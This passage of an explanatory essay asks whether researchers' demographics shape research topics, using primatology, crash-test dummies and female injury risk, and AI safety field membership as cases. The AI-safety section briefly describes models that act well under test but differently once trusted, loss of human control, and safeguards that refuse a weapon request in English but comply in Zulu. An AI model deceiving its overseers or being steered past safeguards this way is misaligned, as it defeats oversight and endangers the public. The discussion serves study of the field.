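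Michael Jennions, a biologist at the Australian National University, gave National Geographic a practical reason for the bias. He said female organs are usually hidden and change shape when dissected, and fewer biologists now have the skills to dissect them. The bias was weaker in research on spiders, whose females often have external genitals. Ah-King and colleagues accept that access matters, but note that medical scanners can now show the internal organs of animals as small as millipedes. They mainly blame old assumptions that females vary little and do not affect the outcome.

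Those assumptions led to a wrong conclusion about the earwig *Euborellia plebeja*. The male's genital organ is as long as his body and fringed with hairs, and biologists thought he used it to remove rivals' sperm. Researchers later examined the female and found that her sperm storage organ was even longer, so a male could not clear it out. Anyone who studied both sexes could have made this correction, and women in this field were no more likely than men to study both.

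### How much credit women deserve

Women were still a minority of primatologists when the field changed. Around 1980 they made up 20% to 30% of the members of the three main professional societies that Haraway examined, about the same share as in the life and social sciences generally. Today women are 50% to 60% of primatologists, according to The Persistent, but most of that growth came after the main changes in the field.

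The birdsong gap gives a rough idea of how much the number of women alone could have changed what primatologists studied. If women had been 25% of primatologists and 2.7 times as likely as men to study females, the field would have produced about 42% more work on females than an all-male field of the same size. Men would still have done more than half of the research on females. Nobody has shown that the gap in primatology was this large, and the results on genital evolution are a reason not to assume it was.

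Women's influence on their colleagues may have mattered more than their numbers. Robert Hinde, a Cambridge zoologist, supervised Goodall and Rowell, and several people told Haraway that the two women had led him to see how complex and individual primates are. Here newcomers influenced an established researcher, as Roy Schafer's students did at Yale, though the evidence is again recollections from people close to the events. Men also helped women enter the field. Washburn, who had promoted the male-centered view of baboons, built the Berkeley program in which at least 18 women earned doctorates on primate evolution and behavior.

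A modest share of women may have had a visible effect on primatology because a primatologist can easily study the sex that others have ignored without leaving her specialty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* notes that feminist ideas seem to have had more influence on sciences whose subjects people understand as having a gender.

Women deserve more credit for some parts of the revision than for others. They deserve little for the discovery that female families organize macaque society, since men made it first in Japan and Sade confirmed it in another species. Rowell and Strum did more than anyone to overturn the male-centered view of baboons, but longer studies would probably have overturned it anyway, perhaps some years later. A woman, Altmann, developed the sampling method, but its benefits did not depend on women using it.

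The evidence that women changed what primatologists study is strongest for research on females' sexual and social strategies. DeVore took up sociobiology at Harvard in the 1970s and taught it with help from Trivers, and by Haraway's account men dominated the early seminars. Hrdy trained in the same program and used the same theory, but she put females at the center of her work. Women who came to Harvard after her told Haraway that her presence had made a major difference to their confidence. The men had access to the theory and the data and had mostly asked about males, so neither the theory nor the institution can explain the new questions. But this compares one woman with a few men, and Hrdy might have asked unusual questions in any field.

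## Is the crash-test dummy a case of researchers' demographics at work?

The crash-test dummy may be the best-known story of male bias in research, but nobody seems to have shown that the engineers' sex had anything to do with the choice of a male body. Safety tests have treated a mid-sized man as the standard adult for about fifty years, and women suffer some injuries more often than men in similar crashes. The usual story is that male engineers modeled the dummy on a man, carmakers built cars to protect it, and women die as a result, but the extra danger to women is more specific than most accounts suggest.

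### A man as the standard adult

A crash-test dummy's sensors record acceleration, force and chest compression, and engineers convert the readings into the probability of an injury such as a fractured skull. To do this, they need to know what the same forces do to a human body, which they learn mostly from tests on cadavers. Most of those cadavers were close in size to an average man, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023), an audit of the dummies used in tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

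NHTSA first included a crash-test dummy in its rules in the 1970s. According to its report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), early work centered on a midsize male dummy, which engineers scaled down to make a small female dummy and up to make a large male one. The male dummy in today's US front-crash tests, the Hybrid III, entered the rules in 1986. It weighs 171 pounds (78 kg), and *Techno décryptée — THOR-05F*, an article on the French-language car site EcoloAuto, compares its build to that of an American soldier of the 1960s.

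NHTSA officials told GAO that the mid-sized male dummy represents average adults of both sexes. That is fairly reasonable for weight, because the average American woman now weighs 161 pounds. But women tend to have less muscle, wider hips and a lower center of gravity than men, which affects how a seat belt holds them.

The small female dummy weighs 108 pounds (49 kg) and represents a 5th-percentile woman, so only about one woman in twenty is smaller. It entered the rules in 2000, partly because airbags were killing and injuring small people, who tend to sit close to the steering wheel. NHTSA describes it as essentially a scaled-down version of the male dummy, with minor changes to parts such as the breastplate. Engineers also mostly scaled its injury limits down from the male dummy's, because few researchers had tested female cadavers.

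Some US tests do put the small female dummy in the driver's seat. The seating plan below comes from NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022).

| US test | Driver's seat | Other seat |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard, full front | Man in some crashes, small woman in others | Same dummy as the driver, front passenger |
| Minimum standard, offset front | Small woman | Small woman, front passenger |
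| Minimum standard, side barrier | Man | Small woman, rear |
| Minimum standard, side pole | Man in some crashes, small woman in others | None |
| Star rating, front | Man | Small woman, front passenger |
| Star rating, side barrier | Man | Small woman, rear |
| Star rating, side pole | Small woman | None |

Cars must meet the minimum standards to be sold in the United States, while the star ratings help buyers compare them. The dummy representing a small woman is in the driver's seat in most of the compulsory tests but in only one of the three rating tests. NHTSA officials told GAO that this arrangement covered a wide range of body sizes without the cost of more tests. The ratings may influence design more than the standards do, since one person GAO interviewed said it was easier to meet the standards than to earn a high rating.

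Euro NCAP, which rates cars in Europe, uses a newer mid-sized male dummy called THOR. Euro NCAP's female dummy is also the scaled-down Hybrid III, which is used in only some of the tests, according to *Ženské figuríny v crashtestech*, an article in the Czech business newspaper e15.

### How much more dangerous are crashes for women?

*Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that women wearing seat belts had 47% higher odds of a severe injury than belted men in comparable US crashes (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%). The data covered 1998 to 2008, and 43% of the drivers were women, according to HealthDay's *Car Crash Injury Risk Greater for Women Drivers* (2011).

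The most famous figure comes from Jason Forman's team at the University of Virginia, which found that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men. The team studied more than 31,000 people in nearly 23,000 front crashes from 1998 to 2015, and controlled for collision severity, the car's model year, and the person's age, height and body mass index (the university's report, Samarrai, 2019, *New Cars Are Safer, But Women Most Likely to Suffer Injury*).

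Journalists often treat the 73% as a measure of the harm done by male dummies. Her Campus' *Our Cars Are Not Built For Us*, for example, attributes the whole gap to the dummies. Forman's team compared women's injuries with men's. They did not compare cars developed with different dummies, so their result cannot show how much of the gap a better dummy would remove.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own crash tests, studied how much of the injury gap between women and men comes from differences in their cars and crashes. In front crashes overall, women were about three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. In *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) then limited the comparison to similar crashes. According to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences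 help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), these were single-vehicle crashes and two-vehicle crashes in which a difference in size or weight would have mattered little. All of them set off a front airbag. Women still had 2.23 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, but the odds of a serious injury other than to the arms or legs were about equal.

*Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), NHTSA's latest injury study, covers crashes from 2000 to 2015 and from 2017 to 2022, including people without seat belts and in every seat. The team built 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six types of crash. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men did in none. Chance alone would have produced about four such results for women, although this comparison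 is rough because the outcomes overlap. About 68% of the people in the data were missing at least one relevant piece of information, which the team filled in statistically.

| Study | Injury | Women's odds relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, belted drivers | Severe | 1.47 (1.28 to 1.70) |
| Forman's team, belted people in front crashes | Serious | 1.73 |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, belted drivers in similar front crashes | Moderate or worse | 2.23 (1.42 to 3.51) |
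| Brumbelow and Jermakian, same crashes | Serious or worse, not arms or legs | 0.98 (0.56 to 1.7) |
| Craig and colleagues, front crashes | Moderate or worse | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) |
| Craig and colleagues, front crashes | Serious or worse | 1.16 (not significant) |
| Craig and colleagues, front crashes | Fatal | 0.82 (not significant) |

Much of the disagreement between the studies is about severity. Researchers grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6. A broken bone or concussion is typically moderate, and a collapsed lung is serious. The gap between women and men is clearest for moderate injuries, especially to the legs. *Examination of Crash Injury Risk as a Function of Occupant* found the same pattern, with women's odds 33.9% higher than men's for moderate or worse injuries but only 4.5% higher for serious or worse ones.

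The studies also differ in how closely they matched the crashes. IIHS reports that about 70% of the women and 60% of the men crashed in cars rather than pickups, SUVs or minivans. That difference alone cannot explain much. If the chance of a serious injury were 3% in a car and 1.5% in any other vehicle, for women and men alike, women's overall risk would be 2.55% and men's 2.4%, a gap of only 6%. Other differences between the crashes must matter more. Within each class, men tended to crash in heavier vehicles, and in side and rear collisions men were more often driving the striking vehicle, which is safer. Forman's controls, as Samarrai lists them, did not include any of these differences.

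IIHS's closer matching also left fewer crashes to study. The confidence interval for serious injuries (0.56 to 1.7) is consistent with either a large disadvantage or a large advantage for women, so the result does not show that the gap is zero.

The age of the car matters too, at least for deaths. NHTSA estimates that women in the front row were 19.9% more likely to die than men in similar crashes in vehicles from model years 1960 to 1999, 9.4% more likely in those from 2000 to 2020, and 2.9% more likely in those from 2015 to 2020. The last figure has a margin of error of 9.8 points, so women's risk in the newest vehicles could be anywhere from about 7% lower than men's to 13% higher. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* estimates that women's risk is about 20% higher than men's at ages 20 to 40, but a statistically insignificant 4.7% higher among belted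 25-year-old drivers of passenger cars in crashes from 2010 to 2020.

Whether to adjust for the vehicle depends on the question. A woman in a small car hit by a pickup is in more danger because her car is lighter, and adjusting for the vehicle hides that danger. But a new dummy would not change her car's weight, so the dummies should be judged by the gap between women and men in similar crashes. For moderate injuries, that gap is still large.

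### Would a different dummy close the gap?

The dummies in NHTSA's tests, male and female, have no sensors in the lower legs, where women's injury risk most exceeds men's. Women's odds of a foot or ankle injury in a front crash were 128% higher than men's in NHTSA's study, according to e15. A carmaker learns nothing about ankles from either dummy, so a male dummy with leg sensors might help women more than a female one without them.

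Tests with male dummies have also protected women. IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* notes that its front tests use a dummy the size of an average man. Yet a good rating in the institute's main front test lowered the odds of most injuries in similar crashes more for women than for men, and lowered the odds of leg injuries about equally for both.

Some evidence suggests that small female dummies also help. NHTSA found in 2003 that smaller people were more likely than mid-sized men to suffer serious injuries in side crashes, and in 2009 it began to require a small female dummy in the driver's seat for a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole. It wanted carmakers to fit side airbags that would protect shorter people. In vehicles with side airbags, the difference between women's and men's risk of death is now close to zero. This shows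 that the airbags worked, and the dummy probably gave companies a reason to install and shape them, but cars improved in many other ways at the same time.

Low-speed rear crashes provide the most direct evidence that the dummy's sex matters. They often cause whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury that most car seats protect men from better than women. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested dummies of an average-sized woman and an average-sized man in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, whose injury records in real crashes differed between the sexes. At 16 km/h the two dummies moved noticeably differently, so testing only one would have been a poor guide to how the other moved. The study covered only two seats, but it linked the dummies' behavior to real injuries, which studies of crash records cannot do.

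### Who asked for a female dummy?

US regulators asked for a female dummy in 1980 and automakers petitioned for one in 1996, long before the recent publicity, according to The Swaddle's *The First Female Crash Test Dummy Is Here. Why the Delay?*. Airbags that killed small drivers gave companies and officials of either sex a strong reason to want a smaller dummy.

The best example of a woman changing the tools is Astrid Linder, who led the Swedish team that built a dummy of the average woman for low-speed rear crashes. It is 162 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, with a flexible spine and joints that reflect women's strength and stiffness. Linder told the BBC that injury statistics showed women were at higher risk in such crashes, so tests ought to represent them. Her male colleagues had the same statistics, and her sex may have influenced how she interpreted them, but one career can't settle this,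 just as Sarah Hrdy's couldn't in primatology.

Women in crash safety disagree. Jessica Jermakian, a vice president of IIHS and co-author of its injury study, said existing tests had "helped women as much as men", though she wanted more research on leg injuries. According to EcoloAuto, Linder thinks even NHTSA's new female dummy, which represents a very small woman, leaves out most women.

Women engineers also helped develop that new dummy. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, three of them women, judging by their first names. But NHTSA's study of women's injuries has seven authors who seem to be mostly men, so interest in the subject is not confined to women. The author lists don't show why the agency started the work.

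Much of the pressure came from outside engineering. The crash survivor Maria Weston Kuhn told Good Morning America that her seat belt had slid off her pelvis and burst her intestine, and that she learned about the disparity in crash testing while recovering. Her motive resembles that of researchers who study problems affecting their own group, but she was not a researcher. As with the rules on including women in medical trials, legislators then pushed a slow agency to act. A House committee called for "equitable frontal crash tests" for female and male drivers in a report on the 2022 budget, and the 2021 infrastructure law ordered the GAO audit. The auditors found that NHTSA had known of the greater risk to women for at least two decades but had not completed its response. Humanetics, which makes the new dummy, also had a financial interest in a rule requiring it.

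No published study seems to link the makeup of safety engineering teams to the dummies they use. Such a study could compare carmakers that have more women engineers with those that have fewer, or test whether women who publish crash research use female dummies more often than men do. The evidence from carmakers so far is about company policy. Volvo has used female dummies since 1995, according to EcoloAuto, and *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026) reports a study in which female passengers were less well protected unless they were in a Volvo. Volvo's cars and customers may differ from other companies' in many ways, and neither report shows that women engineers brought about the policy.

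Researchers' demographics would also have less influence here than in patents or academic papers, because car engineers have to satisfy a regulator's tests, while an inventor can choose a new disease to work on. Engineers do have some freedom, since all six automakers GAO interviewed voluntarily use additional dummies. But protecting a dummy that is not in the official tests earns a car no stars in its safety rating.

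NHTSA's other omissions suggest that the male default did not depend on whom the engineers resembled. Its child dummies are scaled-down adults, although every engineer was once a child. None of its dummies represents people with obesity, who make up more than 40% of American adults. Engineers seem to have scaled one well-studied body because it was cheaper than studying several. A mostly male profession may have found it easier to choose a man's body, but there is no comparable profession of women to test this. The case shows that cost and regulation kept a male default in place, but not that the field's demographics caused it.

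### Where the new dummy stands in late 2026

NHTSA's new dummy, the THOR-05F, is the same size as the old small-woman dummy, but its shape and responses are based on data from female bodies. It has about 150 sensors, including some in the lower legs. Engineers built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. The chest broke in rear-seat tests at 56 km/h, which led to a redesign. NHTSA then analyzed more than 570 tests to check that different copies of the dummy gave consistent results.

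In November 2025 NHTSA published the drawings and manuals needed for a rule on the female crash-test dummy. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said automakers could now buy the dummy and start testing with it, according to NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. Despite that headline, the release required nothing of car companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation will consider the dummy for federal tests only after publishing a final rule, and NBC did not expect it to be used in new-car tests before 2027 or 2028.

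According to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, the agency has yet to finish the injury limits, which require more tests on female cadavers, and the instructions for seating the dummy. It also plans to crash a range of current cars with the updated dummy. So far it has run six such crashes, all with the 2018 design. A similar dummy for side crashes is further behind, with redesigned parts still in production.

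Rules for male dummies have been delayed too. NHTSA proposed a rule on the male THOR dummy in 2023 and was still considering the comments in 2026. Meanwhile, it has kept fixing the older small female dummy. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025), a rule that an automakers' association had requested, revised the specifications of the dummy's chest jacket and spine box.

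Her Campus describes the She DRIVES Act as a proposal by a bipartisan group of senators to require anatomically correct male and female dummies in crash tests. NHTSA wrote its 2026 report at the House committee's request, not in response to a law requiring the dummy. In June 2026, Humanetics' *A Crash Test Dummy Built for Women Wins Top Global Innovation Award* (2026) still described the United States, the European Union and China as moving toward adoption. The notes to a September podcast episode, *America needs fat dummies* (2026), describe federal tests as still relying on the mid-sized man.

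Even a final rule would not add an average-sized female dummy to US tests. Linder's team has built one, though at 62 kg it is about 11 kg lighter than the average American woman. NHTSA is still collecting data to decide whether it needs such a dummy.

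## Would a change in membership redirect AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally (interpretability), train them to do what people want (alignment) and design ways to supervise them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, distinguish it from AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms.

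The answer depends on where one draws the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. Harms to particular groups, such as those from biased hiring software, mostly count as ethics. If AI safety means only what safety researchers study now, fewer of its topics could plausibly depend on who the researchers are.

### Who does AI safety research?

No census of AI safety researchers exists, so the available figures describe volunteers, panels and applicants. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It reports in one place that the sample was 84% male and in another that men outnumbered women nine to one, which would make it 90% male. At most about 20 respondents were women.

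The newest figures come from *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* by MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 new AI safety researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Women were 31% of applicants to the summer 2026 cohort who gave their gender, up from 24% three cohorts earlier. The count leaves out more than a third of the people who completed applications. Selection changed the mix very little, since about 7.8% of the women and 8.2% of the men met the mentors' standard over the four cohorts.

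A third source covers AI risk more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, mostly from North America and Europe, to rate 24 risks in late 2025. For comparison with AI as a whole, WomenTech Network lists women's share of US doctorates in AI research, and HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* gives their share of new AI jobs in 27 countries.

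| Group | Date | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | 2024 | 16% at most |
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | 2025 | 26% |
| MATS applicants (MATS) | 2026 | 31% |
| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard (MATS) | 2026 | 28% |
| US doctorates in AI research (WomenTech Network) | 2024 | 17% |
| New AI roles on LinkedIn (HR Brew) | 2025 | 26% |

These groups differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that women make up a larger share of the people now trying to enter AI safety than of the people already in it, and about the same share as in AI hiring generally.

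The data on race and nationality are poorer. MATS says its results by race are hard to interpret because the groups are small and many applicants to one cohort did not answer the question. Nobody seems to have counted the nationalities or first languages of people who write AI safety papers.

AI safety's membership could change quickly because the field is growing. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications to MATS rose from 878 to 2,210 over three cohorts. The hypothetical field that needed about 17 years to go from 10% to 30% women would take under three if it also grew by 25% a year, with women still half of entrants.

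### When membership mattered in other fields

Four conditions seem to have helped membership influence topics in the earlier cases:

- The problem fell mainly on an identifiable group, as endometriosis and sickle cell disease do. This was not always enough, since Black and white economists wrote dissertations about race at about the same rate.
- Members of the group knew something about the problem that others did not. This condition has the weakest support, because the studies of patents and papers could not separate researchers' knowledge from their interests or their employers' needs.
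- Researchers could choose their topics. Inventors had more freedom than the engineers who design cars to pass a regulator's tests. Freedom to propose a topic also did not guarantee money for it, as Black applicants to NIH found.
- Incumbents met the newcomers and did not have to compete with them. Professors took up research on gender after their universities admitted women, whereas American mathematicians left the fields that Soviet newcomers entered.

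The table applies these conditions to four problems in AI.

| Condition | Sexual deepfakes | Failures in less-used languages | Models that deceive overseers | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on an identifiable group | Yes, mostly women | Yes, speakers of those languages | No | No |
| Members have special knowledge | Some | A great deal | No | No |
| Researchers can choose the topic | In universities, less so in companies | Yes, given access to models | Only with access to capable models | Yes, for theory and policy |
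| Incumbents meet newcomers | Often not | Often not | Yes | Yes |

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI and usually without that person's consent. Most victims are women and girls, so of the four problems, this one is most like women's health. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites research showing that harms involving digital technology disproportionately affect women.

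Victims know things that a model's developer may not, such as how the images spread and which responses from a platform help. But an engineer of either sex can do much of the technical work without that knowledge, such as filtering training data or building a classifier that detects sexual images. Women may therefore influence whether somebody starts the work more than how well it goes.

The earlier gaps between women and men give a rough idea of the composition effect. Suppose women rose from 20% to 40% of AI safety researchers. If they were 35% more likely than men to work on sexual deepfakes, matching the gap for all-female teams in patents on women's health, the field would do about 7% more work on the subject. If they were 2.7 times as likely, as in research on female birdsong, it would do about 25% more. Both calculations assume that men's habits stay the same. If few researchers worked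 on the subject to begin with, even the larger increase would leave it small.

Exposure could add to this, but only if the women joined teams that work on other safety problems. Many researchers would class sexual deepfakes as an ethics or online safety issue. A woman who works on them may publish at different conferences from people who study deceptive models, in which case her arrival would do little to change their interests.

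### Safety failures in less-used languages

"Less-used" languages here are those with less training data. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers but far less text online than German. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon when asked in English may comply when asked in Zulu. It may also miss a threat or a plea for help in a language it handles badly.

In AI safety research, the special knowledge that members bring matters most. A man can run a good trial of a treatment for menopause, but a researcher who speaks no Zulu can't tell whether a model's answer in Zulu is harmful, misleading or nonsense. Machine translation helps because it lets an English speaker run the same test in dozens of languages, but it still misses slang, mixtures of two languages, and insults or threats that only locals would understand.

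For this problem, the right measure of membership is the languages researchers speak, not their sex or their race as American studies record it. Recruiting Zulu speakers of either sex would help with Zulu, but recruiting more women from the same American universities would do little. Counting Black researchers would not distinguish Zulu speakers from people who speak only English, just as the economics dissertation data did not distinguish Ghanaian students from American ones.

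A few speakers could have a large effect. Once someone publishes test questions with reliable translations and scoring rules, any laboratory can use them, just as male primatologists could use focal-animal sampling. Weak safeguards in one language also threaten people who don't speak it, since an attacker in any country can translate a dangerous request into that language. Current researchers therefore have a reason to care that men did not have with endometriosis.

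### Deceptive models and loss of control

A model deceives its overseers if, for example, it follows instructions during tests and behaves differently once people rely on it. Loss of control is more serious and means people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. These failures would affect anyone who depends on the systems, or perhaps everyone, and no sex or nationality has first-hand experience of them.

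The analogy with medicine fails here because AI safety researchers have no group of their own to study. Primatology is not a better comparison, even though women who studied baboons were not studying themselves either. Baboon troops contain females, whom earlier observers had neglected, and a deceptive model has no comparable neglected group.

Assumptions could shape what AI safety researchers study, as they did in primatology, where Thelma Rowell criticized the crude categories used for females. Safety researchers may treat deception as a fault in the model's training and pay little attention to how people come to trust the model. An auditor who investigates fraud or a psychologist who studies lying might instead ask how the overseers came to trust it.

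More than 55% of respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and several asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioral scientists. Such recruits would differ from today's researchers in training, as the Soviet mathematicians differed from the American ones. Recruiting from other disciplines looks like a more direct way to broaden research on deception than recruiting by sex or race.

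The two approaches may overlap. In that survey, women were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science or physics. They were also slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. If women who reached senior posts hired in line with these views, the field's mix of disciplines might change. But a yes-or-no question put to 20 women has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the slight differences could easily be due to chance.

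Nationality may matter more than sex for research on loss of control. People in countries without leading AI companies would share the danger but have little say in what the companies do, so they might have more reason to study treaties or international inspection than one company's safeguards. Nobody seems to have tested whether nationality has this effect.

### How much room do newcomers have?

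Most newcomers to AI safety do not choose their topics freely. Doctoral students usually work on their supervisors' projects, and company employees usually work on their company's models. In 2026, MATS fellows chose which mentors to apply to, but the mentors had already defined the topics.

MATS also favored applicants whose experience was already close to those subjects. For its empirical research track, it based half of the total score on research skills. It multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' subjects, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant, so an applicant with excellent skills but distant experience could lose a fifth of the maximum score. About 600 of some 2,200 applicants reached the next stage.

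The rule applies equally to women and men, and it makes sense for a program whose fellows must start work quickly. But it selects people according to existing topics. A more diverse intake chosen this way would probably change the agenda less than if the same people brought their own questions. MATS could test this by comparing how often women and men had "distant" experience.

### Do groups worry about different general risks?

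Even if loss of control threatens everyone equally, demographics could still matter, because some groups may take certain general risks more seriously than others do. Roytburg and Miller describe a related criticism, the "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from present harms that fall mostly on marginalized people. If the people who rarely suffer those harms are also the most concerned about distant catastrophes, a field made up mostly of them would favor research on catastrophes over research on present harms.

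Surveys of the public find that women are more wary of AI than men. *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that gender was the strongest predictor of attitudes to language models after how much people used them. Men were more enthusiastic about the benefits and less concerned about the risks. In the United States, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that women were more concerned, more opposed to further development and more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits. None of these attitudes was related to being white, a Republican or a Democrat. In a California survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 16% of men and 8% of women supported government use of AI for personal or community decisions.

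If women worried more than men about every risk by the same amount, they might want more AI safety research, but of the same kinds. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) allows a better test of whether women and men worry about different risks, because it gives the share of women among the people who named each risk. The last column below is my calculation and assumes that the sample had equal numbers of women and men.

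| Risk from AI | People who named it | Women among them | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of creativity | 1,496 | 57.5% | 1.35 |
| Harm to mental health | 490 | 56.8% | 1.31 |
| Terrorism | 965 | 55.5% | 1.25 |
| Job losses | 1,864 | 54.0% | 1.17 |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 50.5% | 1.02 |
| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50.4% | 1.02 |
| Bias | 676 | 45.8% | 0.84 |

Women's priorities differed somewhat from men's, but there was almost no gap on loss of human agency, the item closest to loss of control. Men were more likely than women to name bias as a risk, although biased systems often harm women. This is the opposite of own-group topic choice. It may be because people worry about bias once they know how developers train models. Women were 45.3% of the respondents who had that knowledge, almost the same as their share of those who named bias. Women who become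 AI researchers will also have that knowledge, so the public's answers are a poor guide to theirs.

The large surveys of AI researchers have mostly reported on researchers as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome as 5%. Later, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not their main concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared 111 experts by profession, separating safety researchers from academics and people in industry, and asked how familiar they were with safety research.

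These opinions probably differ more by profession than by sex. Leaders of AI safety organizations tend to put the chance of catastrophe several times higher than the 5% median, although the surveys of these leaders used a different wording. People who think the danger is large are more likely to join the field, so these opinions partly determine its membership.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, supplies AI safety researchers. It also provides the best evidence of how priorities differ by group within such a community. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analyzed about 1,850 members' ratings of causes, taking into account age, ethnicity, gender, student status and involvement in the movement. Women and non-binary people gave climate change and mental health higher priority than men did, but Pedersen and Moss report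 no such gap for AI risk. Engagement with the movement was the best predictor of priorities, and highly engaged members gave AI risk more weight.

An earlier round, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, found that being male and being white both predicted a preference for causes concerned with the long-term future. In 2024, men's preference for such causes was only marginal, and ethnicity had no substantial effect on how people would divide resources. Pedersen and Moss caution that the two surveys measured these preferences differently, so the gap may not have shrunk. Their first analysis also suggested that people outside the United States had different priorities, but they dropped country from the final analysis after finding that a few countries, such as the Philippines and India, had probably produced the result.

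These surveys show correlations among people who chose to join the movement. Women who decide that AI risk matters may resemble men who do, even if women in general have other priorities. If so, recruiting more women from this community would do little to change the field's opinions about AI risk, whereas recruiting from public health or trade unions might do more.

Even real differences in opinion between women and men would have a limited effect on a panel's average rating. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate each risk's severity from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tied for the highest average, 3.49. If women had rated one of these 0.3 points lower than men, a panel with equal numbers of women and men would have rated it about 0.07 points lower than the actual panel did. That would break the tie but would not move the risk from the top of the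 list to the bottom. The data are public, so others can check for such gaps if the files record the experts' sex.

### Do women and men write different AI papers?

In 2019 Kostas Stathoulopoulos and Juan Mateos-Garcia of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, compared AI preprints that had at least one female author with those that had none. Women were about 14% of AI authors. Papers with a female author tended to be more applied and to deal more with social subjects, such as fairness and health.

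This correlation predates today's large language models, and the way it counts papers makes it partly a comparison between large and small teams. If 14% of authors are women and teams form at random, 26% of two-person papers will include at least one woman, compared with 60% of six-person papers. Applied research often needs large teams, so it could look more female even if women and men had the same interests.

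*Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026), a newer study of a neighboring field, avoids this problem by counting only first authors. It covers 5,281 papers in three leading library and information science journals. Women were 39% of the first authors, and their share differed significantly from that average in 14 of 17 topics. Men were overrepresented in research on algorithms and information retrieval, and women in research on health information and school libraries.

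The split resembles Nesta's, but this too is only a correlation. The test compares each topic with the overall share of women and does not adjust for the journal or the author's training. A person trained as a school librarian and a person trained as a programmer would choose different topics whatever their sex. The same doubt applies to AI safety, where interpretability has attracted relatively more men among applicants to training programs and governance relatively more women. Many people enter interpretability from mathematics or software engineering and governance from the humanities, and the share of women differs between those subjects.

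### Two groups of authors

AI has the most data on the fourth condition, contact with incumbents. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They searched for keywords typical of safety or ethics and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Safety and ethics had about the same number of papers (2,874 and 2,959), and only 609 papers used keywords from both.

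They then linked co-authors, leaving out people with only one paper. In 83.1% of the links, both authors belonged to the same category. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the figure to 90.7%, so contact between the two sides depends heavily on a small number of people.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a safety paper together makes both coauthors more likely to be classed as safety authors. Their statistical tests shuffled the labels or the links at random, which removes both this built-in resemblance and any real preference for similar colleagues, so the tests can't separate the two. 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

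Some separation between AI ethics and AI safety is still likely, and it would weaken any exposure effect. If newcomers who care about deepfakes or language go into ethics, people who work on deceptive models will rarely share a project with them. A count that combined the two fields would then show more research on those harms, even though safety researchers had not changed their topics. The study is descriptive and covers authors' subjects and collaborators, not their sex or nationality, so it cannot show whether the two groups differ demographically. Classifying the same authors by country or gender would be an easy next step.

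### A test that MATS could run

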